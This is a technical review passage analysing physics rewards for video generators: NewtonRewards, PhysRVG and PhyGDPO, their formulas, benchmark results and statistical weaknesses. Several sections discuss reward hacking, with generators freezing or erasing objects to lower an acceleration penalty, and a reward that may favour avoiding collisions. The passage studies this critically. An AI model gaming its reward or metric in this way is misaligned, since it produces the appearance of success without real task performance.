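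$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{mass}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\| z_t^{\text{gen}} - z_t^{\text{sim}} \big\|^2 .$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two penalties.

Le and colleagues call this second term mass conservation. They argue that a heavier object responds more slowly to a given force, and that an object's appearance gives some indication of its material and hence its mass. But mass has no effect on any of the motions they study. Gravity and friction on a ramp are both proportional to an object's mass, so the mass cancels when calculating acceleration. A falling object accelerates at $g$. An object sliding down a ramp of angle $\theta$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ accelerates at $g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$, whatever its mass.

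Appearance is also a weak guide to mass. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models with four-option multiple-choice questions about simulated objects in realistic scenes. The models identified the type of material 42.6 per cent of the time, but scored only 23.6 to 34.0 per cent on physical properties such as density, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the researchers masked out the object, 12 of 31 models did better, which suggests that they relied more on general knowledge about such objects than on the video. The study did not test V-JEPA 2, so it is only indirect evidence about the features that NewtonRewards uses.

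Research on V-JEPA encoders suggests that their features contain a good deal of information about motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the features of several encoders. The classifiers using V-JEPA's features recognised speed with 81.2 per cent accuracy and the direction of time with 80.8 per cent. Those using features from SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, reached 73.5 and 65.3 per cent.

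*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) simulated T-shaped blocks that looked identical but differed in inertia, bounciness and friction, so these properties could affect V-JEPA 2's features only by changing how the blocks moved. A regression given only the block's position and orientation and the position of the object pushing it, with no video, predicted the features with an error of 0.218, where always guessing the average would score about 1. So in a plain scene with one moving object, matching the features largely means putting the object in the right place.

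When motion depends on mass, the features can reveal the mass. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) describes a test on real videos of objects hanging from a spring, which stretches further under a heavier object. V-JEPA 2's features predicted which of two objects was heavier better than features from a single frame or the objects' volumes did, but this required a classifier trained for the purpose. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, similarly trained a small network to extract elasticity, viscosity and friction from the features, using 10,000 simulated videos for each property. NewtonRewards has no such step and adds up all differences between two sets of features, whatever causes them.

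The term is therefore better understood as a general comparison with the reference video. It penalises an object that disappears, changes its appearance or is in the wrong place. It is a sensible safeguard against collapse, but it requires a reference video, which the acceleration penalty alone does not. This drawback is probably smaller than with PISA, because the generator receives the first four frames of each clip rather than one. Those frames show how fast the object is moving, so fewer continuations are correct.

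### NewtonBench-60K

To train and test the method, Le and colleagues simulated 60,000 clips with Kubric, the program also used to generate PISA's training data. The resulting dataset, NewtonBench-60K, has 50,000 clips for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among five kinds of motion. Each clip lasts two seconds (32 frames) and shows the scene from the side through a fixed camera. The training and test clips share no objects or backgrounds.

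| Motion | Range in the training clips |
|---|---|
| Free fall | starts at rest, 0.5 to 1.5 m above the ground |
| Horizontal throw | 2 to 6 m/s |
| Parabolic throw | 2 to 6 m/s, at 15° to 75° above the horizontal |
| Slide down a ramp | starts at rest near the top, slope of 15° to 45° |
| Slide up a ramp | starts at 3 to 4 m/s, same slopes |

Half of the test clips stay within these ranges. The others go beyond them, with higher starting points, launch angles of 75° to 90°, ramps of 45° to 60° and uphill speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second.

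This is a much wider range of motion than PISA's, but the free-fall clips contain little falling. A drop of 0.5 to 1.5 metres takes 0.32 to 0.55 seconds. If the clip begins at release, the generator receives the first four frames and produces only two to five more before the object lands. The remaining 23 to 26 frames show the impact and what follows. The acceleration penalty therefore applies to few frames of free fall, and it counts every correct landing as an error.

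The uphill slides raise a similar difficulty. While the object rises, friction and gravity both pull it downhill, but once it stops and slides back, friction pulls uphill. Its acceleration therefore changes at the turning point. (The paper's formula for the uphill slide subtracts friction where it should add it. This does not affect training, because the penalty never uses the value of the acceleration.)

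### Gains in simulation and on real falls

Le and colleagues started from Open-Sora 1.2, the generator Li and colleagues had used for PISA, and fine-tuned it on the 50,000 training clips. From that checkpoint they trained one copy with NewtonRewards and one with each of PISA's three rewards, using the same settings. This compares the rewards more fairly than results from separate papers would, but it does not show how much the generator would have gained from further fine-tuning without any reward.

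The evaluation uses PISA's three measures and adds velocity error and acceleration error, which compare the motion of the object's centre, frame by frame, with its motion in the simulated reference. The last column gives the published average percentage improvement over fine-tuning across all five measures.

| Training | Trajectory error | IoU | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average gain |
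|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.1098 | 0.1103 | 0.2792 | 3.3244 | – |
| PISA flow reward | 0.1042 | 0.1179 | 0.2799 | 2.7217 | 7.61% |
| PISA depth reward | 0.1079 | 0.1146 | 0.2875 | 3.4652 | 0.37% |
| PISA mask reward | 0.1099 | 0.1138 | 0.2796 | 3.2943 | 0.65% |
| NewtonRewards | 0.0962 | 0.1266 | 0.2628 | 3.0432 | 9.75% |
| NewtonRewards, acceleration penalty only | 0.1055 | 0.1165 | 0.2737 | 2.5348 | 8.10% |
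| NewtonRewards, mass term only | 0.1109 | 0.1145 | 0.2793 | 3.3321 | 0.25% |

NewtonRewards was the only one of the four complete methods to improve all five measures. It also improved the average for each of the five motions, with the largest gains on parabolic throws (12.7 per cent) and uphill slides (11.7 per cent). PISA's flow reward came second overall. It did well on free fall and parabolic throws but made downhill slides clearly worse.

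The five changes listed for the flow reward average 7.2 per cent rather than 7.61, and those for the depth reward average roughly zero. More importantly, the average hides the fact that neither method did better on every measure. NewtonRewards had a clear lead in trajectory error and IoU, but PISA's flow reward reduced the acceleration error more (by 18.12 per cent, against 8.46 per cent), although its formula has no acceleration term.

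On the test clips outside the training ranges, NewtonRewards improved on fine-tuning by 8.60 per cent on average and by 16.09 per cent in acceleration error, so the benefit extends somewhat beyond the training conditions. Its acceleration error on these clips was still 5.16, well above the 3.32 that fine-tuning alone achieved inside the ranges. Le and colleagues report no results for PISA's rewards on these clips, so the comparison between the two methods holds only inside the training ranges.

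They also tested the generators on PisaBench's 361 real falls and report an average gain of 4.15 per cent, although the five changes they list average 4.95 per cent. Most of the gain comes from IoU, which rose by 18.69 per cent, from 0.0198 to 0.0235, but at either value the generated and real objects hardly overlap. The other four measures improved by 1.05 to 2.43 per cent.

The starting point was also poor. After fine-tuning on NewtonBench-60K, the generator had a trajectory error of 0.1716 on the real falls, about the same as the 0.175 that Li and colleagues measured for Open-Sora with no physics training. Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.076. The two evaluations may differ in details such as frame rate and resolution, but the gap is too large to conclude that NewtonRewards trained Open-Sora to reproduce how real objects fall.

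### Better scores with less movement

When Le and colleagues trained a generator with the acceleration penalty alone, the mean speed in its videos fell by two thirds, from 0.1017 to 0.0339, and objects disappeared. Le and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, since an object that is still or no longer exists has no changing acceleration to penalise. There are similar concerns about motion collapse with other physics rewards, but few papers measure it this directly.

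The same generator scored well in the main results table, which gives no sign that objects were vanishing. It improved on fine-tuning in all five measures. Its average gain of 8.10 per cent was higher than for any of PISA's rewards and only 1.65 points below that of the full method. Its acceleration error was the lowest of all, 23.75 per cent better than fine-tuning.

This is partly because the evaluation computes acceleration from the object's centre in three successive frames, with the weights 1, −2 and 1, which magnifies small errors in position. If a reference object's downward speed grows by 2 pixels per frame in every frame, a frozen object has an acceleration error of exactly 2, because its own acceleration is zero. A generated object that falls along the reference path, but whose measured height has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, has an acceleration error of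 about $\sqrt{1+4+1} = 2.45$. The frozen object therefore has the lower error, even though the other one falls correctly apart from a slight wobble.

Impacts can have the same effect. If a generated ball bounces one frame too late, its acceleration is badly wrong in two frames, the one where the reference ball bounces and the one where the generated ball does. A ball that never moves is badly wrong only in the first of these.

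Disappearing objects are a separate problem. As in PISA, the published formulas don't specify how to handle empty masks, so frames without the object may add nothing to the trajectory, velocity or acceleration error. IoU rose from 0.1103 to 0.1165, although disappearances should lower it if the evaluation counts an empty mask as zero overlap. Either the evaluation leaves out frames with empty masks or improvements elsewhere outweighed them.

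Le and colleagues' explanation, that freezing is an easy way to reduce the residual, fits only part of their data. Without the mass term, the vertical residual fell from 0.00114 to 0.00033, but the horizontal one almost doubled, from 0.00051 to 0.00099. With both terms, the residuals were 0.00051 and 0.00019. The generator trained solely to minimise the residual therefore had a larger total than the one that also had to match a reference, possibly because an object that vanishes in mid-flight causes an abrupt change in flow. The collapse looks more like a bad solution that training got stuck in than a perfect exploit.

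The full method also reduced movement, to a mean speed of 0.0714, which is 30 per cent below the fine-tuned generator's. Le and colleagues regard this as meaningful motion, and it is when compared with the collapsed version. But they give no mean speed for the simulated videos, so we cannot tell whether the objects now move at the right speed or too slowly. Fine-tuning alone may have left the background flickering, in which case some of the lost speed was flicker rather than object motion.

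The slowdown also complicates the evidence from the residual, which Le and colleagues use as a direct test of whether generated motion obeys Newton's laws. If the listed residuals are squared, as in the training formula, a 30 per cent reduction in speed would by itself roughly halve them. The actual reductions were 62 per cent horizontally and 55 per cent vertically. Trajectory error is better evidence for the full method, as it fell by 12.39 per cent, compared with 3.92 per cent for the collapsed version. Such results would be much easier to interpret alongside the objects' mean speed in the reference videos and the share of frames in which the tracker still finds the object.

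## PhysRVG, which rewards tracked paths and collisions

Zhang and colleagues published PhysRVG in January 2026 and list it as an ECCV 2026 conference paper. Its reward compares an object's path in the generated video with its path in a recording, and gives extra weight to the frames around collisions. The software locates collisions by searching an object's path for sudden acceleration. NewtonRewards, by contrast, counts every impact as an error because the object's acceleration changes abruptly. PhysRVG is the main example of GRPO with a reward based on object tracking. In their survey of GRPO, Liu and colleagues describe the reward as physics-engine-based, but computing it involves no physics engine.

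### From five frames to a reward

Each training clip shows a moving rigid object and has 49 frames at 30 frames per second. The generator receives the first five frames and produces the other 44, about a second and a half of video.

Zhang and colleagues marked the moving object by hand in the first frame of every clip, and in collision scenes they also marked the object it hits. Starting from these marks, SAM 2 produces a mask of each marked object for each frame. It tracks two colliding objects in separate passes, because tracking both at once often gave much less accurate masks. The centre of the mask is the object's position, and the error $o_t$ is the distance in pixels between this position and the object's position in the recording in frame $t$.

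To find collisions, the software subtracts successive positions to get velocities, and successive velocities to get accelerations. Suppose a ball's positions are 0, 6, 12, 18, 18 and 18 pixels. Its velocities are 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0, and its accelerations are 0, 0, −6 and 0. The −6 marks when something stopped the ball. By Newton's second law, if an object's mass is constant, a sudden change in its acceleration means a sudden change in the force on it.

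This test is sensible, but it can report false collisions and miss real ones. If SAM 2's mask jumps to a similar object nearby, the jump also looks like a collision. A pendulum's acceleration peaks at each end of its swing although nothing touches it, and whether those peaks count as collisions depends on how sharp the test requires a peak to be. A gentle contact may produce no clear peak.

The reward is the negative of the weighted average error over the $n$ generated frames:

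$$R = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t w_t\, o_t .$$

In the preferred setting, $w_t$ is 3 at a collision, 2 in adjacent frames and 1 elsewhere. Neither the peak search nor SAM 2's ordinary masks give a useful gradient, but GRPO doesn't need one.

As with NewtonRewards, the opening frames remove much of the ambiguity that affected PISA, but collisions bring some of it back. For example, a billiard ball 40 pixels wide might strike an identical ball at 7 pixels per frame. If the first ball's line of travel passes 30 pixels from the other's centre, the struck ball leaves at 49° to that line. If it passes 32 pixels away, the struck ball leaves at 53°. The struck ball's two possible positions are about 12 pixels apart 22 frames after the collision. A small error in the first ball's path can therefore reduce the reward considerably, even if the generated collision is physically correct.

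### The Mimicry-Discovery Cycle

PhysRVG starts from Wan2.2 5B, an open generator that normally works from text or a single image. In the first stage, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights for 16,000 steps so that it could continue a video from five frames. They drew on a collection of about 10 million videos, mostly general footage. The second stage applies the reward to about 650 annotated clips of collisions, falls, rolling objects and pendulums. It lasts 250 steps. In each step, 32 processors each generate 20 continuations of one clip, which makes 640 videos per step and 160,000 in total.

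Zhang and colleagues add a Mimicry-Discovery Cycle to help when every video in a group is bad. If the group's average weighted path error is above 8, training combines GRPO with the ordinary flow-matching loss, which pulls the generator towards the recorded footage (mimicry). If it is below 8, training uses GRPO alone (discovery). During mimicry, GRPO still reinforces the least bad video in the group.

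The final path error on the test set depended heavily on the threshold. It was 15.03 with a threshold of 8 and 16.97 with a threshold of 12. A threshold of 4, which triggers mimicry more often, gave 22.39, worse than the 17.25 from GRPO without any mimicry. Zhang and colleagues say this is likely because too much imitation of pixels stops the generator from exploring. They acknowledge that the threshold has to be tuned for each task.

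When the reward stage updated all the generator's weights, the reward collapsed early and never recovered, so that stage trains only a small adapter. The project page by Zhang and colleagues describes training all parameters of every transformer block, but this may refer to the first stage. The reward stage also depends on adequate fine-tuning beforehand. With 250 reward steps in each case, the path error was 37.23 after 6,000 fine-tuning steps and 15.08 after 30,000, which was no better than after 16,000.

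GRPO needs some randomness in the denoising process, and PhysRVG confines it to two consecutive steps out of 16. One experiment varied where those two steps could fall. The path error was lowest, 15.03, when they came from the noisiest quarter of the process, and it rose to 15.58 with the noisiest half and 17.07 with the noisiest three quarters. This fits the evidence that an object's path is settled in the first few steps. Adding randomness to all 16 steps raised the error to 27.24, but each update then takes more compute and every run had the same compute budget, so part of that increase may come from making fewer updates.

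### Gains on about 50 test videos

The accompanying benchmark, PhysRVGBench, has about 50 clips not used in training. They show collisions, free falls, rolling and pendulums, and come from the internet, video games, the researchers' own recordings and existing datasets such as PISA's. In the video-game clips, the path treated as correct is the one the game's software produced. Every clip has the same prompt, "The video shows rigid body motion", so the generator has to rely on the opening frames.

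| Training | Path error | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 162.78 | 0.15 |
| Adapter only | 48.60 | 0.41 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.27 | 0.38 |
| Full fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.61 |
| Full fine-tuning, then the cycle | 15.03 | 0.64 |

As with PISA, fine-tuning before the reward was introduced accounts for most of the reduction in path error (79 per cent). GRPO accounts for about 20 per cent and the mimicry term for the remaining 1.5 per cent. But GRPO removed 63 per cent of the error left after fine-tuning, while the flow and depth rewards in PISA's original experiments removed about 12 per cent. GRPO also raised IoU by 0.23, as much as fine-tuning had. Because IoU is not part of PhysRVG's reward, this gain is better evidence of improvement than a lower path error alone, although both measures depend on SAM 2.

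Some of the fine-tuning gain probably comes from the extra input rather than from better physics. The base generator was built to start from one image, which can't show how fast a ball is rolling. An object that crosses the frame at 7 pixels per frame travels 308 pixels during the generated part of the clip. If a generator left the object still, its average error would be 158 pixels, about the same as the base generator's. *RigidBench* reports that full fine-tuning of the same base generator on 5,000 simulated clips, with one opening image, reduced the error in three-dimensional paths by about 20 per cent, whereas PhysRVG's fine-tuning reduced its two-dimensional error by 72 per cent.

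The reward stage also adds a set of clips focused on rigid-body motion, and the ablation has no run that continued ordinary fine-tuning on those clips from the same checkpoint. The improvement from 46.27 to 17.25 therefore combines the effects of the reward and the new data. The data probably doesn't explain all of it, because the drop is much larger than any achieved by longer general fine-tuning, but it is unknown how much the reward contributed.

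The smaller differences are less certain. The published experiments compare 14 settings of the full method, apparently on the same 50 or so clips, and 15.03 is the best result. Choosing the best of many runs on a small test set somewhat overstates its performance. This hardly affects the gain from GRPO, but it could account for much of the two-pixel gain from the cycle. The distribution of results is better evidence for the cycle, which increased the share of videos with a path error below 5 and reduced the share between 15 and 25.

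Comparisons with other generators are harder to interpret, because most rivals received one image while PhysRVG received five frames. Zhang and colleagues observe that generators given an opening video follow the correct motion better than those given an image, since video is a more reliable guide to motion than text. Reporting the two groups separately would be fairer. *Physics-IQ Verified*, a revised form of the Physics-IQ benchmark, has separate modes for a single image and a three-second opening, as *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes. PhysRVG also beat the best rival that received an opening video, which is the more informative result.

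Outside its own benchmark, PhysRVG showed clear gains on VideoPhy-2 and high visual quality on VBench, which includes Dynamic Degree. However, the ablations report only path error and IoU, so they don't show whether the reward stage itself improved the VideoPhy-2 ratings or changed the amount of movement. General motion collapse is unlikely on PhysRVGBench, because a frozen object would have a large path error wherever the recorded object moves far.

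The reward depends only on the tracked object's path. Zhang and colleagues show failures in which objects change colour after a collision, and one in which an extra ball appears as the original turns. They attribute these errors to the narrow reward, which does not penalise them.

Independent comparisons are still scarce. *MotionCore* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) tested several physics-aware generators on RigidBench, but not PhysRVG. Its own system keeps the generator's weights fixed and uses a separate network to compute the objects' paths, including collisions, which the generator then renders. This raised IoU from 0.167 to 0.272 for one small generator. These scores can't be compared with PhysRVG's 0.64, because RigidBench uses different scenes and supplies only one opening image.

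### Did the unweighted reward lead to avoided collisions?

Zhang and colleagues state that they introduced the collision weights because the unweighted reward led the generator to favour simple straight motion and avoid collisions. This failure would be harder to notice than motion collapse, because objects would keep moving and Dynamic Degree might not change, even though the hardest part of the motion would be missing.

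PhysRVG's reward could plausibly teach a generator to ignore the deflection in collisions it can't yet predict. Suppose a glancing collision should deflect a ball by 45° without changing its speed, but the generator can't yet predict the new direction. If the ball continues in a straight line, its error is 0.77 times the distance it should have travelled since the collision. If it stops, the error equals that distance. If it leaves at the right speed in a random direction, the error averages 1.27 times that distance. Straight motion gets the highest reward of the three, so GRPO would tend to reinforce it until the generator starts to get some collisions right.

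*EVA* (2026) reports a related failure in robot videos after GRPO training with a reward for motion that a robot could execute. After prolonged training, some high-reward videos showed incorrect contacts, and others were nearly static and never completed the task. The reward is quite different from PhysRVG's, but the result confirms that GRPO can raise a motion score while producing incorrect contacts.

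The direct evidence for the claim about PhysRVG is mainly visual. In the published examples, objects disappear or follow inaccurate paths after fine-tuning alone. Adding the unweighted reward makes the motion smoother but still gives incorrect collisions, and the weighted reward gives correct ones. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and the averages hardly change:

| Weights (ordinary, adjacent, collision) | Path error | IoU |
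|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15.41 | 0.64 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 15.03 | 0.64 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 15.08 | 0.64 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 16.17 | 0.63 |

The preferred weights reduced the path error by 0.38 pixels, or 2.5 per cent, and left IoU unchanged. The strongest weights gave worse results than using no weights. On such a small test set, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

One reading is that the weighting really has little effect, as the formula gives reason to expect. The extra weight applies around the moment of contact, before a wrong outcome has moved the objects far from the correct path. Suppose a ball moving at 7 pixels per frame should stop on impact halfway through the generated frames but carries straight on. Its errors over the remaining 22 frames add up to 1,771. If the weight of 3 falls on the first frame after contact and the weight of 2 on the frames either side, the weighting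 adds 28, or 1.6 per cent. With only five frames left after the impact, it would add 27 per cent. The weights also leave the order of the three outcomes in the glancing collision unchanged, because they multiply all the errors in a given frame by the same factor.

This assumes that the weights come from collisions in the recording. But the published pseudocode runs the collision detector inside the loop over generated videos, right after extracting the object's path, which suggests that the weights come from the generated video. In that case, a ball that misses its target would have no spike in acceleration and so get no extra weight, while a ball that collides but leaves at a slightly wrong angle would get it. The weighting would then encourage missed collisions, which it was meant to prevent.

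The other reading is that the weighting does improve collisions, but the averages can't show it because they cover all four kinds of motion and every generated frame, whereas a collision lasts only a few frames. *RigidBench* offers some support. All eight generators in its comparison had their largest path errors on free fall, even though free fall involves only one moving object and the collision tasks involve several. It attributes this to early errors in a fall affecting many later positions, while collision errors are concentrated around shorter events.

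But path error does increase when a video misses a collision. The ball that should have stopped halfway is off its correct position by 40 pixels on average. Correcting that one video would lower the average over 50 clips by 0.8 pixels, twice the improvement that the weighting produced. If the unweighted generator had often sent objects straight through each other, and the weighting had fixed this, the table should show a larger gain. Improvements could be harder to see in the averages if they involved collisions near the end of a clip, or objects that merge briefly or recoil just before they touch. Given the published numbers, it is more likely that the weighting had a small effect.

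Counting collisions would be a more direct test. *IMPACT* (2026), a November paper on collisions in generated video, matches each predicted impact with one in the simulated reference if they occur close enough in time. It calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted impacts that are correct with the share of reference impacts that were predicted. A generator that makes objects miss each other would score badly, however short the collisions are. PhysRVG's training software already detects impacts, so it could supply most of what such a count requires.

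## PhyGDPO, which prefers real footage to generated video

PhysRVG's reward needs a rigid object that a tracker can follow and a recording of the one correct path. A gymnast's handspring or a shattering glass has neither. In *PhyGDPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) train on such scenes with a much simpler rule that always ranks a real video above a generated one. They posted the method in December 2025, and Meta published it in January 2026. The name stands for physics-aware groupwise direct preference optimization, an extension of DPO.

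The rule doesn't require a formula for correct motion. Unlike GRPO, it still provides a good example to reinforce when every generated attempt fails. The preferred video is real footage, so it is always physically correct and includes whatever difficult motion the camera recorded. But real footage also differs from generated video in texture, camera work and compression, and the generator may learn those differences instead of the physics.

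### Selecting the footage

Cai and colleagues started with a million captioned videos. They gave each caption and frames from its video to Qwen2.5 72B, a vision-language model. In fixed steps, the model listed the objects, materials, actions and forces, removed anything the frames did not show, explained how the forces led to the outcome, and rated the richness of the physics from 0 to 1. Camera movement, stylised images and scenes showing only the aftermath of an event lowered the rating. The 135,000 text-video pairs whose ratings passed a threshold form the PhyVidGen-135K dataset.

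The model also wrote longer captions with physical explanations, but training used the original captions. The model's errors could therefore affect which videos entered the dataset, but not whether the physics in those videos was correct.

A second step favours difficult actions. A text-matching model grouped the captions by action, and VideoCon-Physics rated the best-matching videos for each action. VideoCon-Physics is a model from *VideoPhy* (2024), trained on human ratings of generated videos. It scores agreement with the prompt and physical commonsense separately, each from 0 to 1. If the average score for action $k$ is $S_k$, its difficulty is $d_k = 1 - S_k$, and its share of the training set is proportional to $e^{3d_k}$. An action with an average of 0.3 gets 3.3 times as many places as one with 0.7, as long as there are enough videos. The budget was 20,000 pairs, but the final set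 had 17,000, presumably because some actions had too few videos.

The stated purpose is to find actions that the generator renders badly. But in the published description, the judge rates samples from the filtered dataset, which are real videos. If that is what happened, a low average identifies actions that the judge has trouble with in real footage, which may not be the ones the generator renders badly.

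### From pairs to groups

Wan2.1-T2V-14B, the larger version of Wan2.1, then made videos for the 17,000 prompts from different random seeds. These are the losers. Ordinary DPO compares one winner with one loser, whereas Cai and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives the probability that one item comes first in a whole group. For a real video $x^w$ and $m$ generated videos $x^{l_1},\dots,x^{l_m}$, with $r$ standing for a video's quality,

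$$p = \frac{e^{r(x^w)}}{e^{r(x^w)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x^{l_j})}} .$$

With $m=1$ this is the formula behind ordinary DPO. As in ordinary DPO, no separate network computes $r$. It is replaced by how much more probable the generator in training makes a video than the frozen reference does. The loss for the group becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{x_j}\Big),$$

where $x_j$ measures how far training has shifted the generator towards loser $j$ relative to the winner.

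Computing this takes $2m+2$ passes through the network, because both the trained and the frozen generator must process every video in the group. Cai and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound that splits into pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\, m\,\gamma_j \,\log \sigma\Big( -\alpha_j\,\beta\, T\,\big(\Delta^w - \Delta^{l_j}\big)\Big)\Big] .$$

As in ordinary DPO, $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^{l_j}$ measure how much worse the trained generator predicts each video than the frozen generator does. $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\alpha_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are weights for each loser. Each update needs only one real video, one of its losers and one noise level.

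The bound removes most of what the group model had added. Suppose $x_j$ is 2 for one loser and 0 for two others. The group loss pushes on the first loser 7.4 times as hard as on each of the others. With both weights set to 1, the ratio in the bound is only 1.8, because the bound treats each pair separately. If $\alpha_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are constant, the bound is ordinary DPO averaged over several losers and multiplied by a constant. Any practical benefit from the group model probably comes from training the generator on several of its failures for each prompt.

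### How the judge sets the weights

VideoCon-Physics scores every generated video before training. If its two scores for loser $j$ are $s^{sa}_j$ for agreement with the prompt and $s^{pc}_j$ for physical commonsense, then with the published settings

$$v_j = 1 - \tfrac12\big(s^{sa}_j + s^{pc}_j\big), \qquad \alpha_j = 0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma\big(5(v_j - 0.5)\big), \qquad \gamma_j = 2 + 1.2\,\sigma\big(2(v_j - 0.4)\big).$$

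Both weights grow with $v_j$, so worse videos count for more. At the start of training, a pair's influence is proportional to $\alpha_j\gamma_j$, which is 2.81 for a video with the worst possible scores and 1.28 for one with perfect scores.

A generated video that the judge rates as flawless therefore still counts as the loser, with 45 per cent of the maximum influence. If its physics really is correct, the generator can learn from the pair only about other differences, such as appearance. But the judge never decides which video wins, and it scores a fixed set of videos, so the generator cannot get a higher reward by exploiting the judge during training.

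### Sharing one set of weights

DPO normally keeps two full generators in memory, the one in training and the frozen reference. Cai and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only a small adapter on the attention layers. A layer with weights $W$ computes with

$$W + s\,BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that hold the adapter. Setting $s=1$ gives the generator in training, and setting $s=0$ gives the reference.

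On the 1.3-billion-weight version of Wan2.1, this reduced memory use from 48.7 to 25.3 gigabytes and the saved file from 5.3 gigabytes to 84 megabytes. Some of the saving comes from training far fewer weights rather than from dropping the second copy. The adapter also scored slightly higher on VideoPhy-2, at 0.141 against 0.137. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which also uses real videos as winners, found that updating all the weights often led to grid patterns, blue frames or flicker, while adapters were more stable.

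### Results on benchmarks and with people

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of videos that its judge rates at least 4 out of 5 on both agreement with the prompt and physical commonsense. Its hard subset covers 60 actions on which an earlier generator, CogVideoX-5B, never met that standard. PhyGenBench, from *Towards World Simulator* (2024), checks whether the key event in a prompt, such as an egg breaking on a rock, occurs and whether events happen in the right order.

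| Generator | VideoPhy-2, all prompts | VideoPhy-2, hard | PhyGenBench | People who preferred PhyGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 14B | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.40 | 86.5% |
| VideoDPO | 0.137 | 0.017 | 0.54 | 89.4% |
| PhyT2V | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.50 | 88.5% |
| Sora 2 | 0.151 | 0.039 | – | 67.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.153 | 0.044 | – | 64.4% |
| PhyGDPO | 0.163 | 0.050 | 0.55 | – |

VideoDPO applies DPO to generated videos, and PhyT2V uses a language model to add physical detail to prompts. PhyGDPO came first in every column, but several of the margins are small. *CorrFlow* (2026), a later training method tested on the same set, reports that VideoPhy-2 has 590 test prompts, 180 of them hard. The 4.5-fold improvement on hard actions that Cai and colleagues emphasise is therefore a rise from two passing videos to nine, and Veo 3.1 had eight. Over all prompts, PhyGDPO passed on 96 and the untrained generator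 on 76. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 12 videos.

The main results also appear to compare PhyGDPO with VideoDPO trained on an older and weaker generator, VideoCrafter2, because VideoDPO's score there is identical to the one listed elsewhere for that generator. When Cai and colleagues trained VideoCrafter2 with each method, PhyGDPO scored 0.143 and VideoDPO 0.137, a difference of about three videos.

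In the human study, 104 participants each judged 48 pairs of videos, choosing the one that better followed physical laws. Cai and colleagues give a margin of error of at most 2.4 percentage points. But every published percentage matches a whole number of participants out of 104 (70 for Sora 2, 67 for Veo 3.1), which suggests that the figures count people rather than individual judgements. In that case, the margin for the two closest comparisons is about nine points. The preference over the untrained generator is still far larger than that.

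The study matters because the training judge and the VideoPhy-2 judge are closely related. They are different models, as Cai and colleagues say, but Bansal and colleagues made the VideoPhy-2 judge by further training VideoCon-Physics, the training judge, on 50,000 human annotations. The two may therefore miss the same errors. PhyGenBench uses other models, and Cai and colleagues also rescored the VideoPhy-2 videos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. PhyGDPO again came first, with 0.553 against 0.412 for the untrained generator and 0.537 for Sora 2. Its lead over the untrained generator therefore does not depend on that family of judges, though Gemini scored VideoDPO and PhyT2V below untrained Wan2.1, while the VideoPhy-2 judge scored them above it.

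### Where the gain comes from

The ablation adds one part of the method at a time. Converted from shares to numbers of videos, the results are:

| Training of Wan2.1 14B | Passed, of 590 | Passed, of 180 hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 2 |
| DPO with the shared adapter | 86 | 5 |
| Group model added | 92 | 7 |
| Judge's weights added | 96 | 9 |

Half of the overall gain came before either the group model or the judge's weights were added. The judge's weights account for four videos of the gain, and that may be an overestimate, because Cai and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the weights on this same benchmark and kept the best. The worst combination scored 0.158, barely above the 0.156 without the weights.

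Supervised fine-tuning contributed less than it did with PISA or PhysRVG. On the 1.3-billion-parameter generator, fine-tuning the same kind of adapter raised the VideoPhy-2 score from 0.123 to 0.128, while PhyGDPO raised it to 0.141. Imitating real footage therefore accounts for less than a third of the gain, and contrasting that footage with the generator's own failures accounts for the rest.

### Physics or the look of real footage

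The look of the footage probably matters a great deal. Film grain or a colour cast fills the frame, so it can affect the loss more than a small ball on the wrong path. Once the generator can distinguish real videos from generated ones by any cue, the loss is low and further training does little to teach it the other cues. The effect should be weaker at high noise levels, where coarse motion forms and fine texture is invisible, although camera movement is still visible.

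Du and colleagues saw something like this when they used ordinary DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, with real videos as the winners. The loss dropped abruptly while the generator's errors on both real and generated videos increased, and its output eventually broke up into a grid-like blur. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the real videos kept training stable. PhyGDPO has no such term, but its published results show no similar collapse.

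Training on the same prompts, once with real winners and once with generated winners of equally good physics, would settle the question, but Cai and colleagues did not run that experiment. They compared their method with two other versions of DPO on "the same data", but if those runs used the same real winners, the comparison does not test the choice of real over generated video.

PhyGDPO's dataset ablation comes closest to separating better physics from the general look of real video. When the full method was trained on randomly chosen videos, the generator's videos passed on 87 prompts, so more than half of the gain did not require selecting for physics. This is what one would expect if much of the benefit came from the general look of real video, although random footage also obeys physical laws. Selecting physics-rich videos and difficult actions, with the number of pairs unchanged, raised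 the total from 87 to 96. The preferred videos were real in both cases, so the look of real footage can't easily explain the nine extra passes. They could come from better physics or from more training on the sports and object interactions that VideoPhy-2 tests.

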